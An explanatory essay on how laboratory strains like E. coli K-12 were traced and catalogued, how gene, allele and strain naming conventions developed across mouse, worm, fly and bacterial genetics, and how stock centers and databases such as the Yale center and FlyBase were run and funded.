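Bacteriologists isolated K-12 in 1922 from a patient recovering from diphtheria, and Stanford University used it in teaching laboratories for years. *Laboratory strains of Escherichia coli K-12* (Browning, Hobman and Busby, 2023) reports that Charles Clifton and Edward Tatum began using it in research in the 1940s. Tatum produced mutants that could not make certain nutrients and grew only if he supplied them.

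Joshua Lederberg, a student at Columbia University, wanted to find out whether bacteria can mate. He planned to mix two mutants with different nutritional needs and look for offspring that had neither need. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Development of Bacterial Genetics*, his own strain was sterile, so his adviser suggested working with Tatum and his mutants. Some of these had two defects each, which made a positive result easier to trust. If one defect reverses by chance in one cell in ten million, two reverse together in about one cell in 100 trillion. A test tube holds far fewer cells than that, so a colony that grows without supplements has almost certainly combined genes from both parents. Lederberg (1987) recalls in *Genetic Recombination in Bacteria* that the cross succeeded in 1946.

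K-12 could mate because it carried the F plasmid, a ring of DNA that lets one bacterium pass genes to another, though nobody had chosen the strain for that reason. Once geneticists could cross K-12 mutants, each new mutant was more useful because it could be combined with the others, much as happened with the worm strain N2. Browning and colleagues add that K-12 strains cannot establish themselves in the human gut, which makes them safer to work with. The K-12 strain MG1655 was the first to have its genome sequence published, in 1997, and W3110 followed.

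### Bachmann's pedigrees

By the early 1970s, laboratories had made thousands of K-12 mutants and numbered them separately, and few people knew how the strains were related. Barbara Bachmann, curator of the new Coli Genetic Stock Center at Yale University, set out to reconstruct their descent. She went through Lederberg's strain cards and record book, visited other laboratories, and wrote to the people who had isolated the strains to check her conclusions. *Pedigrees of some mutant strains of Escherichia coli K-12* (Bachmann, 1972) gives the results in 33 pages.

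One of Bachmann's corrections shows how an error could spread. Some K-12 strains, called Hfr strains, carry the F plasmid in their chromosome and transfer their genes in a fixed order from a fixed starting point. In 1971 she concluded that a strain long used at Yale as "Hfr Cavalli" was a different one, which François Jacob and Élie Wollman had isolated in Paris. It had arrived described as a "Cavalli-type" Hfr and was then carelessly labeled "Hfr Cavalli." The two strains had nearly the same starting point, so a mating experiment might not have exposed the mistake. Bachmann then had to trace the strain through several collections and correct the records in each.

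Bachmann needed the pedigrees partly to number alleles. If two strains inherited a mutation from a common ancestor, they have the same allele and should share a number. If they acquired mutations in the same gene separately, the alleles may differ in their effects and need separate numbers. Before sequencing became routine, pedigrees were often the best evidence of which had happened.

Pedigrees also help researchers find mutations that a strain's description omits. The mutation *supE* kept turning up in descendants of a strain called Y10, and someone had once demonstrated it in Y10 itself. Bachmann wanted to know when it first appeared, because any strain descended from the first carrier might also have it.

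The work depended on strains and pedigrees that other people had kept. In a letter to Tatum, Bachmann (1975) mentions a six-week trip to Europe to collect both. She also asks him for some of the earliest K-12 mutants, because Lederberg could supply only a few and the center still lacked several that it "certainly should have".

### What the name K-12 leaves out

Many papers call both MG1655 and W3110 "wild-type" K-12. Both descend from a strain called W1485, and neither closely resembles the strain the diphtheria patient carried. The pedigree drawn by Browning and colleagues shows exposure to ultraviolet light, which causes mutations, and selection on several growth media. According to the summary of Bachmann's chart on EcoliWiki, a community website, researchers derived W3110 through three intermediates, using ultraviolet light, a medium that selects for swimming bacteria, and a test for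 the ability to use the sugar galactose. MG1655 does not appear in the 1972 charts, but Bachmann published its pedigree in a later chapter.

MG1655 and W3110 have both lost the F plasmid that first made K-12 useful, along with lambda, a virus that lay dormant in the original chromosome. W3110 also has a large chromosomal rearrangement that MG1655 lacks. MG1655 has a partly repaired version of *rpoS*, a gene that helps cells survive stress, while many other K-12 strains have a version that makes a shortened protein.

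MG1655 and W3110 share a mutation, *rph-1*, that slows their growth unless their food supplies pyrimidines, which are building blocks of DNA and RNA. Cells read the letters of a gene in groups of three, and *rph-1* shifts the grouping partway through the gene *rph*. The cell then makes a shortened form of RNase PH, an enzyme that processes RNA. The mutation also lowers the output of the next gene, *pyrE*, because cells copy the two genes into RNA together. The bacteria then run short of pyrimidines, which the *pyrE* enzyme helps make.

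A researcher who did not know about *rph-1* could misread a simple feeding experiment. If she added a nutrient mixture containing the pyrimidine uracil and MG1655 grew faster, she might conclude that the mixture benefits *E. coli* in general. However, some or all of the gain could come from relieving a pyrimidine shortage peculiar to these strains. She could check by repairing *rph* in MG1655 and repeating the test.

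Going back to an older strain does not solve the problem. Browning and colleagues sequenced two stocks, EMG2 and WG1, that the Yale center had catalogued as wild-type K-12. Both still carried the F plasmid and lambda, but WG1's F plasmid was about a third smaller. WG1 lacked the *rph-1* mutation found in EMG2 but had other defects, including one in a DNA repair gene. Neither stock could make the O antigen, a chain of sugars on the surface of most wild *E. coli*, because an inserted piece of DNA had broken the pathway in EMG2 and a large deletion had removed part of it in WG1.

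EMG2, MG1655 and W3110 share *rph-1* and several other mutations that WG1 lacks. The simplest explanation is that these mutations arose in a common ancestor of the three after WG1's line split off, but this doesn't fit the published pedigree. *Unveiling the Hybrid Genome Structure of Escherichia coli RR1 (HB101 RecA+)* points out that Bachmann's pedigree first lists *rph-1* in W1485, not in its wild-type parent. Perhaps nobody added the mutation to the parent's description after finding it, or perhaps stocks of the parent differ. Nobody knows when EMG2 or WG1 reached the Yale center, so we can't tell from the sequences alone which explanation is right.

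Some changes probably spread because they suited experimenters. In EMG2, an insertion in the F plasmid keeps gene transfer switched on, which makes transfer easier to study. Storage did more damage, because before laboratories froze bacteria, they kept them for years in tubes of agar, where mobile pieces of DNA jump into new places and break genes. Ferenci, Zhou and colleagues (2009), in *Genomic Sequencing Reveals Regulatory Mutations and Recombinational Events*, sequenced a version of another popular K-12 strain, MC4100, and counted 194 differences between it and other K-12 sequences. They assigned most of these differences to particular branches of the lineage and found that one change affecting gene regulation had arisen during storage.

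### Which MG1655?

Even a full strain name can cover several different stocks. Freddolino, Amini and Tavazoie (2012), in *Newly Identified Genetic Variations in Common Escherichia coli MG1655 Stock Cultures*, found seven mutations in commonly used stocks of MG1655 that do not appear in its reference sequence. The mutations probably disable *glpR*, which controls how the cell uses glycerol, and *crl*, which helps the cell switch on genes for surviving stress. Two laboratories could therefore both report using MG1655 but get different results when they grow it on glycerol or starve it.

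In *Rapid evolution of silver nanoparticle resistance in Escherichia coli*, for example, the researchers bought MG1655 from the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) and sequenced it. Every copy they read was missing 776 letters from the gene *crl*. Because they had sequenced the starting stock, they could tell that this deletion had not evolved in response to silver.

The Palsson lab at the University of California San Diego warns that "there is probably no actual strain" with the standard MG1655 sequence. The lab gives its own wild-type stock a separate name, BOP27, and lists how it differs from the reference. Even a single colony may not be uniform, since most of the lab's sequencing runs show one segment of the chromosome in both its normal and reversed orientations.

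Frederick Blattner's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin got MG1655 from the Yale center and deposited it there again after sequencing it, according to the laboratory's website, the UW E. coli Genome Project. Having the sequenced stock on deposit makes such differences easier to trace. The stock is listed as "MG1655(Seq)", number CGSC 7740. The laboratory also gave the strain to ATCC, where it is number 700926.

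A catalogue number identifies a specimen better than a strain name because it refers to a single deposit. Researchers can grow MG1655 for years and still call it MG1655, whatever mutations it gains. Readers of a paper that cites CGSC 7740 know where its bacteria came from and can order a culture from the same deposit. The Wisconsin laboratory also mailed MG1655 directly to other researchers for years, and those cultures have the same name but no catalogue number.

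The catalogue number still identifies only the source of a culture, not what happened to it after it left the center, and the Yale and ATCC deposits could diverge. Browning and colleagues recommend sequencing laboratory stocks, which is now cheap. If a researcher reports both the catalogue number and the sequence of her own culture, others can check how far it has changed.

### The Coli Genetic Stock Center

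*Preserving US microbe collections sparks future discoveries* (Boundy-Mills, McCluskey and colleagues, 2019) traces the center's origin to about 6,000 strains that the Yale geneticist Edward Adelberg had collected. The center was already operating in 1971 and grew partly by taking in collections from scientists who were retiring or changing jobs. Lederberg gave it 3,516 freeze-dried strains when he became president of Rockefeller University in 1978. Frank Stahl, who helped show how DNA replicates, gave it more than 4,000.

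Many of these strains sat unused. In a memo to Lederberg, Bachmann wrote that she had never opened several of the strains he had sent, because nobody had asked for them and they were not ancestors of any strain she had charted or distributed. The strains were freeze-dried, so they cost little to keep.

By 2015 the center held about 28,000 cultures, according to an NSF award listed by Grantome, a database of research grants. They contained more than 8,000 different mutations, with verified mutations in over 90 percent of the 4,111 genes then identified in K-12. They included the Keio collection, a set of strains that each lack one gene. In the early 2010s the center sent more than 7,000 strains a year to about 3,600 laboratories.

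The center was also the recognized authority for assigning numbers to new *E. coli* alleles, and it helped coordinate gene names. This role suited a curator, who had to know what each strain contained to answer requests. For the same reason, Bachmann took over the standard map of the K-12 chromosome in the mid-1970s. The map measured the distance between genes by how many minutes apart they entered a recipient cell during mating, with the whole chromosome taking 100 minutes. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Bachmann (1981) calls making the map "one way to offend a great many people simultaneously" and describes reconciling conflicting data from different laboratories and settling disputes over gene symbols.

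The NSF provided most of the Yale center's funding. One award covered about 76 percent of the cost of the collection and its databases according to the summary on Grantome, or about 70 percent according to the project report on the same page. User fees and Yale covered the rest. At Bloomington, users now pay about 80 percent of the costs, so losing a grant would have hurt the Yale center much more.

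Federal support may also have shrunk. An award that began in 1999 provided $1,967,271 (according to Grantome) over about four and a half years, or roughly $440,000 a year. The award for 2015 to 2018 provided $498,749, or roughly $170,000 a year. The comparison is rough because the center may have had other grants in either period.

### The fire and the closure

In March 2019 a transformer exploded and caught fire in the Yale building that housed the center. Boundy-Mills and colleagues report that people moved all the freezers out and soon returned them, with minimal losses of strains. The center had also backed up 9,700 strains at the federal laboratory in Fort Collins, Colorado, that stores a copy of the worm collection. That laboratory returns strains only to the institution or investigator that deposited them, so the backup protected the strains against fire but could not replace the center's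 work of distributing them to researchers.

The Yale center survived the fire but closed less than five years later. Its successor, the E. coli Genetic Resource Center, now distributes its strains. A notice dated January 1, 2024, on the successor's *CGSC DB-WebServer* says that the Yale center "has been discontinued" and directs questions to John Wertz, the Yale center's former curator. The new center's *Contact Us* page gives a mailing address in Cheshire, Connecticut. The new center ships bacteria on small paper disks wrapped in sterile foil, which last about two weeks at room temperature.

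The notice gives no reason for the closure, and there appears to be no public explanation elsewhere. The successor's pages do not name a funder. The National Agricultural Library's *CSBR* page lists an NSF award to the Yale center that ran from 2018 to 2021. A funding gap after 2021 may have caused the closure, but universities also close collections when their priorities change.

The closure put the center's records at risk as well as its strains. The 2018 award described the center's database of genotypes, histories and pedigrees as unique. In October 2024, nine months after the center closed, the successor announced that it was still moving the database to its own website. Researchers who find "CGSC 7740" in an old paper need that database to identify the strain, and they can order it only if the successor keeps it.

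## Rules for naming genes, alleles and strains

A catalogue number such as CGSC 7740 identifies a deposit of *E. coli* without describing it, but geneticists usually want a name to identify one thing uniquely, describe it, and record where it came from. These purposes conflict when knowledge changes, because correcting the description means changing an identifier that should stay fixed.

The name of the fly gene *white* is mildly misleading. It comes from the eye color of flies in which the gene is broken, and the working gene makes eyes red. Mouse geneticists do more to keep names up to date. They first name a new mutation for how the animal looks or moves, and when they find the gene responsible, they attach the old symbol to the gene's symbol. The mutation *ttw*, for "tiptoe walking", was thus renamed as an allele of the gene *Enpp1*. The new name is more informative, but anyone looking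 for all the papers on the mutation has to search for both names.

A name that precisely describes a mutation can become outdated. Researchers named one mutation in the mouse gene *Tyk2* E775K because it replaced the amino acid glutamate (E) with lysine (K) at position 775 of the protein. The numbering has since changed, and cells can make several versions of the protein, so the same change now falls at position 802, 779, 675 or 616, depending on the version. The mouse naming rules discourage names of this kind.

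*Murine allele and transgene symbols* (Perry and Smith, 2021) describes allele names as a compromise between being specific, stable, unique, informative and reasonably short. A mouse gene and allele symbol together can be at most fifty characters long. In an older version of the mouse rules, still available from Mouse Genome Informatics, a gene name is above all a unique identifier.

### Three names, symbol by symbol

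B6.129P2-*Apoe*(tm1Unc)/J is a strain of mice without a working gene for apolipoprotein E, which helps clear fats from the blood. Geneticists normally print the part in brackets as a superscript. The International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice sets out the order of the symbols in its *Guidelines for Nomenclature of Mouse and Rat Strains* (2024).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
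| B6 | The host strain, C57BL/6, which supplies the genetic background |
| . (period) | The strain is congenic: breeders backcrossed the mutation into the host strain |
| 129P2 | The donor strain, from which the mutation came |
| *Apoe* | The altered gene |
| tm1 | "Targeted mutation 1", the first that the laboratory made in this gene |
| Unc | The University of North Carolina, where researchers made the mutation |
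| /J | The Jackson Laboratory, which produced this congenic strain |

A semicolon in place of the period would mean that the mice had a mixed background, with fewer than five generations of backcrossing. The donor's name is also useful because some 129P2 DNA remains around *Apoe* even after many crosses, and a careful reader will want to know what other genes it contains.

A strain's name leaves out some important facts. The committee requires ten generations for a full congenic strain but lets breeders put the period in the name from the fifth, and it does not allow the name to include the number of generations. Two strains with the same style of name could therefore differ about thirtyfold in their expected amount of unlinked donor DNA. *Genetic quality assurance and genetic monitoring of laboratory mice and rats* recommends sending animals with a "rodent passport" that includes a full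 description of the mutation, the test for detecting it and the traits researchers have observed.

The worm name CB1370 *daf-2(e1370)* III is a strain name followed by a genotype. According to *A Transparent Window into Biology*, CB is the code for strains from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, where Brenner worked, and *e* is the lab's code for alleles. The 1370 after CB is the strain's serial number. *daf-2* was the second gene in a class named for abnormal formation of the dauer, a dormant larval stage that worms enter when food is scarce. The allele is *e1370*, and III is the chromosome that carries the gene.

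The strain and allele numbers match here, but they don't have to. *Pre-dauer starvation rapidly and reversibly reduces niche proliferative signaling* lists CB1370 alongside DG2389 *glp-1(bn18)* III, a strain from one laboratory that carries an allele from another. Because strains and alleles are named separately, any number of strains can carry *e1370* without confusion. The gene's name is less helpful, because it refers only to larvae. Geneticists kept it even after finding that *daf-2* encodes a receptor for insulin-like hormones and that *e1370* can roughly double a worm's lifespan.

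A commonly listed genotype for *E. coli* MG1655 is F- lambda- *ilvG*- *rfb-50* *rph-1*. The first two symbols mean the strain has lost the F plasmid and the virus lambda. *ilvG*- is a defect in a gene for making certain amino acids. *rfb-50* is allele 50 in a group of genes for making the surface sugars of the O antigen, and *rph-1* is the mutation that leaves the bacteria short of pyrimidines.

Bacterial geneticists list only departures from the normal state, so readers assume that any unlisted gene is normal. This assumption is risky because a written genotype can include only known mutations. For example, the genotype listed for MG1655 omits the *glpR* and *crl* mutations found in common stocks.

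### How laboratories coin names without asking

Researchers who study the plant *Arabidopsis* number the alleles of each gene in order. As *Naming CRISPR alleles* explains, *idm3-4* is the fourth mutation in the gene *idm3*. To name the next one, a researcher has to know that nobody else has used the number five. *E. coli* alleles have the same problem, so the Yale center had to assign their numbers.

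Worm geneticists use laboratory codes to avoid duplicate names. A laboratory applies once for a strain code and an allele code, as WormBase's *Genetic Nomenclature for Caenorhabditis elegans* describes, and then assigns its own numbers. Michael Glotzer's laboratory has the allele code *xs*, so it could call its 110th variant *xs110* without consulting anyone. The name will be unique as long as the registry never issues a code twice and the laboratory never reuses a number. The head of each laboratory is responsible for its numbering.

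Mouse and rat researchers get their codes from the Institute for Laboratory Animal Research, part of the US National Academies. They use the codes for substrains as well as alleles. C3H/HeH, for example, is a substrain that Harwell (H) in England derived from Walter Heston's (He) substrain of C3H. The committee wants these codes to accumulate in a substrain's name, because each new colony can diverge genetically.

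A laboratory code protects against duplicate names only if people include it. Worm researchers use the name *juEx1* for a piece of added DNA from the laboratory with the code *ju*, but *Keeping neurons in shape with fats* notes that papers sometimes shorten such names to *Ex1*. The short form is clear within one paper, but many other laboratories may have their own *Ex1*.

Gene names need more central control than allele names do, because two laboratories can discover the same gene independently. Researchers therefore ask WormBase to approve each new gene name. *WormBase 2024* reports that 10,838 of the worm's 19,984 protein-coding genes have an approved name. The rest have only a systematic label, which named genes have too. For example, *mec-7* is also ZK154.3, the third predicted gene on a particular cloned piece of DNA. If a gene has a well-studied human counterpart, WormBase now prefers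 to name it after that. Readers may therefore be able to identify the human gene from a newer name, while an older name such as *daf-2* describes a mutant worm.

### Where the rules came from

Mouse geneticists published their first naming rules in 1939. *In the name of reproducibility* (Mallapaty, 2018) reports that their committee chose the rules by ballot, with 23 of 43 members voting for symbols based on the gene's initial, such as *dw* for dwarf. The committee's successor now reviews the rules every year and has added the prefix "em" for mutations made with gene-editing tools such as CRISPR.

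Fly geneticists held no comparable vote. Bridges and Muller wrote a note on nomenclature for the second issue of Bridges and Demerec's newsletter in 1934, and Bridges and Katherine Brehme's catalogue of the known mutants followed in 1944. By Bangham's account, later editions remained a principal reference until the early 1990s, when the database FlyBase took over much of their role. FlyBase now also maintains the naming rules.

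The bacterial rules began with *A proposal for a uniform nomenclature in bacterial genetics* (Demerec, Adelberg, Clark and Hartman, 1966), which recommended three lowercase letters for a group of related genes, a capital letter for the particular gene and a number for the allele. If nobody yet knew which gene in the group a mutation affected, a hyphen replaced the capital letter. A geneticist could therefore write *rfb-50* before anyone had traced the mutation to the gene now called *wbbL*. Demerec had co-founded the fly newsletter, and Adelberg's strains became the core of the Yale collection, so both men knew the problems that disorderly stock lists could cause.

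*A uniform genetic nomenclature for the nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (Horvitz, Brenner and colleagues, 1979) proposed ways to name worm genes, mutations and strains and to avoid duplicates. WormBase now supervises the system with the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center (Tuli, Daul and Schedl, 2018, *Caenorhabditis nomenclature*). These bodies have no legal power over researchers, and their authority comes mainly from the researchers who accept the rules and the journals, databases and collections that apply them.

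### What makes researchers comply

Journals that ask for standard names still need someone to check them. John Sundberg, a veterinary pathologist at the Jackson Laboratory, finds naming errors in almost every paper he reviews, according to Mallapaty. The laboratory checked its staff's papers for correct names before publication, but few institutions are so strict. In 2013 a team led by Nicole Vasilevsky examined 238 articles from 84 journals and could identify the mouse in only 67 percent of mentions.

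Confusing two names with similar everyday meanings can ruin an experiment. Sundberg recalls a complaint from a researcher whose "nude" mice had all rejected transplanted tissue. Nude mice lack T cells, the white blood cells that drive rejection, so they should have accepted it. But someone had ordered "hairless" mice, which are cheaper and have only a mild T-cell defect.

Databases have more leverage than reviewers because researchers want something from them. *Rat Strain Ontology* explains that the rat community's database checks each strain name researchers submit, then issues an identifier for them to cite in their paper. Researchers who ignore the rules may also lose readers. WormBase uses software to search published papers for properly named genes, alleles and strains, so it may miss findings published under nonstandard names (*Looking for naming conventions and guidelines?*).

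Stock centers often correct nonconforming strain names rather than refuse the strains. Curators at the European mouse archive standardize the strain names that donors submit, according to *INFRAFRONTIER*, and the Jackson Laboratory revises its strain names when the rules require it, according to its *Nomenclature for Mouse Strains*. This takes staff time, but a center that turned strains away over their names would lose useful material. A center also has to keep its own names current, and Mid-America's outdated names counted against it before it closed.

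Bangham reports that Bloomington may begin discussing names for a large set of flies with the donors and FlyBase while the donors are still writing their paper, before the names are in print and hard to change. The donors may want to keep the symbols they use locally. FlyBase wants names that fit its rules for similar constructs and will make sense to later users, while Bloomington needs valid FlyBase symbols that fit on a vial. Each can delay the others, so they usually compromise.

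### Gene symbols that turned into dates

These negotiators had no reason to consider how spreadsheet software would handle gene symbols. Human geneticists had named one gene *SEPT2*, because its protein belongs to the septin family, and another *MARCH1*. When a researcher opened or typed a list containing these symbols in Microsoft Excel, the default settings converted them to 2-Sep and 1-Mar. Excel stores dates as numbers, so changing the cell's format back to text does not restore the symbol.

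Bioinformaticians warned of the problem in 2004. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) scanned spreadsheets published with papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files, 704 (about 20 percent) contained these errors.

The problem persisted after it was publicized. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors: Lessons not learned*, found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers from 2014 to 2020, or 31 percent. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the later study covered more journals and its software also caught dates that had become five-digit numbers. Neither rate measures how many conclusions were wrong, since a paper counted even if a single symbol in a long supplementary list had changed.

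By 2020, the committee that names human genes had changed the symbols that Excel read as dates. For example, *SEPT1* became *SEPTIN1* and *MARCH1* became *MARCHF1*. In 2023, Microsoft added a setting to turn off the conversion. Older papers and files still contain the old symbols, so databases have to keep them as synonyms.

Excel also altered identifiers that had no meaning. It treated 2310009E13, a catalogue number for a mouse DNA clone, as a number in scientific notation and displayed it as 2.31E+19. This rounding can make different clones look the same.

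### Numbers that identify without describing

A Research Resource Identifier (RRID) is a code that authors cite to show which organism, antibody, cell line or other resource they used. A group of journals began testing the system in 2014. The code does not describe the resource. For organisms, it is often a prefix added to a number that a collection or database already uses. SciCrunch's *Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center* gives the prefix for that center's flies as RRID:BDSC_, so the white-eyed stock 3605 is RRID:BDSC_3605.

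Permanent numbers are most useful when researchers have called one thing by many names. Mouse Genome Informatics' *Targeted Allele Detail* gives the allele *Apoe*(tm1Unc) the number MGI:1857129 and lists ten other names for it, including "ApoE-KO", "EKO" and the misspelling "AopE(-)". The record links 2,235 references to the allele. A reader can find the record from any of the ten names, and the number will stay the same even if the gene's symbol changes.

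But the allele's number does not identify a mouse strain, since 33 available strains carry the allele. The congenic strain B6.129P2-*Apoe*(tm1Unc)/J has the stock number JAX:002052. SciCrunch's *Resource Summary Report* (2025) lists another identifier, RRID:MGI:4358709, for mice with two copies of the allele and a mixed background that includes 129P2, C57BL/6 and DBA. A researcher who cites this second identifier for the congenic strain has given a valid number for different mice, and few readers would notice. Readers would be more likely to spot the mistake in a descriptive name, which is a good reason to print both the name and the number.

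### Fixing names before the categories are settled

Early rules can make a field's first, immature categories hard to change. In mouse names, a slash separates a strain from its substrain, but DBA/1 and DBA/2 are separate strains, and BALB/c is not a substrain of anything. The committee keeps these old names as exceptions because they are well known. Changing a rule also creates work. The committee has withdrawn a special format it once allowed for certain mice bred from three C57BL/6 sublines, but it still has to explain in its guidelines how to read those names.

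Defenders of early rules can reply that opaque identifiers stay the same when names change. A community can number its material immediately and revise the descriptions later without losing track of what they refer to. This works when only the name changes, as with the *Apoe* allele.

Numbering works less well when researchers discover that they have been treating two things as one. For example, researchers used the name N2 for two worm stocks with different lifespans. A single number would have hidden the difference just as the name did. Curators could have issued separate numbers once someone noticed, but they could not have worked out from "N2" which worms an older paper had used. Numbering each stock separately from the start would have preserved that information, even if nobody yet knew that it mattered.

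Waiting for mature categories before setting naming rules also causes problems. Bacterial geneticists published their uniform rules twenty years after Lederberg's first successful cross, and Bachmann then had to untangle the numbering that laboratories had used in the meantime. Better names would not have spared her all of that work, since much of it concerned parentage. Worm geneticists had a system five years after Brenner's 1974 paper, and *e1370* still refers to the same *daf-2* allele, although ideas about what the gene does have changed greatly. Laboratory codes and serial numbers require almost no theory of the organism, so a field can adopt them early with little risk. Waiting makes much more sense for names that describe what a gene does.

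## Databases that tie specimens to findings

A stable name such as *e1370* is of little use unless researchers can look up what the mutation does. Geneticists do this in a model organism database, which links a species' genes and alleles to observed traits, the strains that carry the alleles and the papers that report the evidence. Biologists called curators read the papers and write many of the entries by hand.

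Other resources each hold part of this information. A stock list such as Bloomington's catalogue shows which flies a researcher can order, and a sequence archive stores DNA sequences. A literature index such as PubMed finds papers that contain a given word, but authors use different words for the same thing. Baldarelli, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Mouse Genome Informatics*, report finding 60 differently named fields for the age of a sample in one outside resource. A researcher who consulted all of these to learn how the loss of *white* affects climbing would still have to read the papers.

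### How a paper becomes a record

Suppose FlyBase curates the paper by Rickle and colleagues that compared white-eyed flies with their red-eyed siblings. *tagtog*, a paper on software for finding gene names, describes two stages of curation. In the first, a curator or one of the fly paper's authors lists its genes and flags the kinds of data it contains, such as a new allele. In the second, a curator adds the alleles and other details and describes what the fly paper reports about them.

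The curator has to determine exactly which alleles the flies carried. That is fairly easy here, because the paper gives a stock number for its white-eyed flies. Older papers can be harder, because many fly genes have had several names. For example, *FlyAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) lists *N*, *Ax* and *fa* as other names for *Notch*.

Next, the curator translates the paper's findings into a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of defined terms. One paper may report that flies "climbed poorly" and another that they showed "impaired negative geotaxis", but if curators give both findings the same term, one search will find both papers. Many of these vocabularies are ontologies, which also arrange terms from general to specific. *PomBase in 2026*, an update on the fission yeast database, gives an example in which "ATP-dependent protein folding chaperone" comes under "protein folding chaperone",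 so a search for the broader term can include the narrower one.

FlyBase uses one ontology for body parts and another for behavior and biological processes. The second has fewer than 200 terms, which curators had used to describe more than 159,000 phenotypes by 2013, according to *The Drosophila phenotype ontology*. Curators can use these terms to record that a mutation impairs movement, but finer points, such as whether climbing declines faster with age, have to go into free text, which is harder to search.

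Bloomington's staff do much of the linking between stocks and these records. When they add a stock, they check the donor's genotype and publications against FlyBase, as *An Introductory Guide to Using Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center and FlyBase* explains. If FlyBase already has the allele, they add its FlyBase number to the stock's entry. If nobody has curated the donor's paper, they ask FlyBase to curate it.

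Finally, the record cites the paper as its source. *Exploring FlyBase Data Using QuickSearch* describes the result as links between a phenotype term, an allele, a gene and a reference. A reader can start from any of these and reach the others.

FlyBase attaches findings to genes, alleles and added pieces of DNA, so its record for *w1118* combines results from flies with different genetic backgrounds. A reader who wants to know exactly which flies climbed badly, and what the controls were, has to follow the citation back to the paper.

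### From the Red Book to FlyBase

Fly geneticists once kept this record in print. Bridges and Brehme published a catalogue of mutants in 1944. Dan Lindsley and colleagues compiled its successor, known as the "Red Book", which described the known genes, mutations and chromosome abnormalities. A printed catalogue starts to go out of date as soon as it appears, and according to *tagtog*, the number of research papers on flies rose from about 1,000 in 1980 to more than 2,000 a year from 2001.

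In April 1989, at a fly conference in New Orleans, Lindsley told Kathleen Matthews, the manager of the Bloomington center, that the latest Red Book would be his last. Kaufman recalls that the center's stock lists were already in an electronic archive at Indiana University, and that Lindsley wondered whether the same system could hold the kind of material in his book. The following year, at a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, volunteers including Matthews agreed to build a database.

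FlyBase started in 1992 as a simple database of stocks, with other files to download. About twenty years later, it had more than 2.5 million report pages and drew on over 42,000 research papers, according to *FlyBase 102*. In 2008, five full-time curators in Cambridge, England, went through every article in each new issue of about 35 journals (*Natural Language Processing in aid of FlyBase curators*). Bilder and Irvine counted more than 2,400 new fly papers a year in 2017. Five curators handling all of them would each need to finish about two every working day.

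### Worms and mice

WormBase grew out of software for the project that sequenced the worm genome. Its staff still maintain the reference sequence and also curate papers. They regularly receive strain data from the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center and give each strain a permanent number. They also attach some phenotypes to whole strains, which is useful when a strain differs from N2 in several places and nobody knows which difference is responsible.

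WormBase's curators cannot keep up with the literature. According to *WormBase*, an earlier update from the database's team, one or two full-time curators could handle 200 to 300 papers on phenotypes a year, while worm researchers published more than 700. WormBase therefore asks authors to help by correcting, on a web page, the list of likely genes, alleles and types of data that its software finds in their new papers. *WormBase 2024* reports that about 31 percent of authors responded in the year to September 2023, up from 20 percent in 2019.

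Mouse Genome Informatics is based at the Jackson Laboratory. Its curators focus particularly on mouse models of human disease and on where and when genes are active in developing embryos. The database catalogues more than 680,000 features of the mouse genome, including 63,750 genes. Its 2024 paper gives no staff count but lists 37 authors. A similar paper on the fly database *FlyBase*, by Öztürk-Çolak, Marygold and colleagues (2024), lists 32. These lists are only a rough guide to staffing, since they include senior scientists with other jobs and may include part-time employees.

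### How FlyBase lost its funding

FlyBase said in a 2025 letter to users that its main grant was more than $2 million a year. At 2,400 papers a year, that is roughly $800 per paper, including the cost of the website. Bilder and Irvine argue that this kind of work is extremely cost-effective because without it, each scientist would have to track down the same information. If a record saved twenty researchers an hour each and their time cost $50 an hour, it would save $1,000.

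The grant came from the National Human Genome Research Institute, part of NIH, and went to Harvard University. Harvard passed some of the money on to teams at Cambridge, Indiana University and the University of New Mexico as subawards. The institute had renewed the grant in April 2024, and it was due to run until January 2029.

In May 2025 the US government canceled the FlyBase grant along with billions of dollars in other funding for Harvard, which it accused of failing to confront discrimination and antisemitism on campus. Norbert Perrimon, who led the grant, said the database was in trouble only because its money went through Harvard. The grant made up about 90 percent of FlyBase's funding and paid about 16 salaries, according to The Transmitter's *FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations*. FlyBase had been collecting voluntary fees from users for a few years to build up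 its funds, but it had reported them as income on the grant, so they were frozen too.

Harvard paid the staff for a few months and then refused a request for more funding. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Funding Cuts Endanger the Massive Fruit Fly Database*, a spokesman said the relevant fund supported only members of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and Perrimon's main appointment was at the medical school. Harvard laid off all eight of its FlyBase employees, four of them part-time. The New Mexico team lost its only curator.

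The other two teams found emergency money. Cambridge got enough for one to two years from European fly laboratories, the university and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Indiana got enough for a year from Kaufman's reserve funds and an NIH supplement to the Bloomington stock center's grant. By October the US teams had raised about $150,000, according to The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux*. The canceled grant had provided more than that every month. In an October update, FlyBase (2025) said the site would stay open for another year but named six long-standing staff members who had left.

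A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the cuts to Harvard were unconstitutional, but the ruling brought FlyBase no money at first. In March 2026 FlyBase announced that the institute was again funding its US teams but had terminated the Cambridge subaward, according to Virtual Fly Brain's *FlyBase Funding*. That subaward had paid five curators who read the literature, according to the University of Cambridge's donation appeal, *Drosophila Genetic Database*.

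In July 2026 FlyBase was still asking laboratories to contribute $250 a year for each fly researcher. It warned that without these contributions the database would become "frozen in its current state". If all of the roughly 7,800 researchers who use the Bloomington center paid, they would raise about $1.95 million, nearly as much as the old grant. Cambridge needs only part of that sum, but contributions are voluntary, and voluntary payments were not enough to sustain the stock centers at Umeå and Bloomington. Steven Marygold, a Cambridge curator, is coordinating work on a subscription model, according to the International Society for Biocuration's *2026 Excellence in Biocuration Advanced Career Award Recipient* (2026).

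If FlyBase were frozen, it would keep its old records but fall behind by about 200 papers a month at 2017 rates. The freeze would also affect other resources, such as Virtual Fly Brain, a database of the fly nervous system, which would stop getting new records of genes, alleles and stocks from FlyBase.

FlyBase was vulnerable because one agency supplied nearly all of its money through one university, and the fees that might have served as a reserve were tied to the same grant. It did not lose its funding over complaints about its work, as the Mid-America stock center did. Bloomington has its own grant, so the flies were not at risk in the same way.

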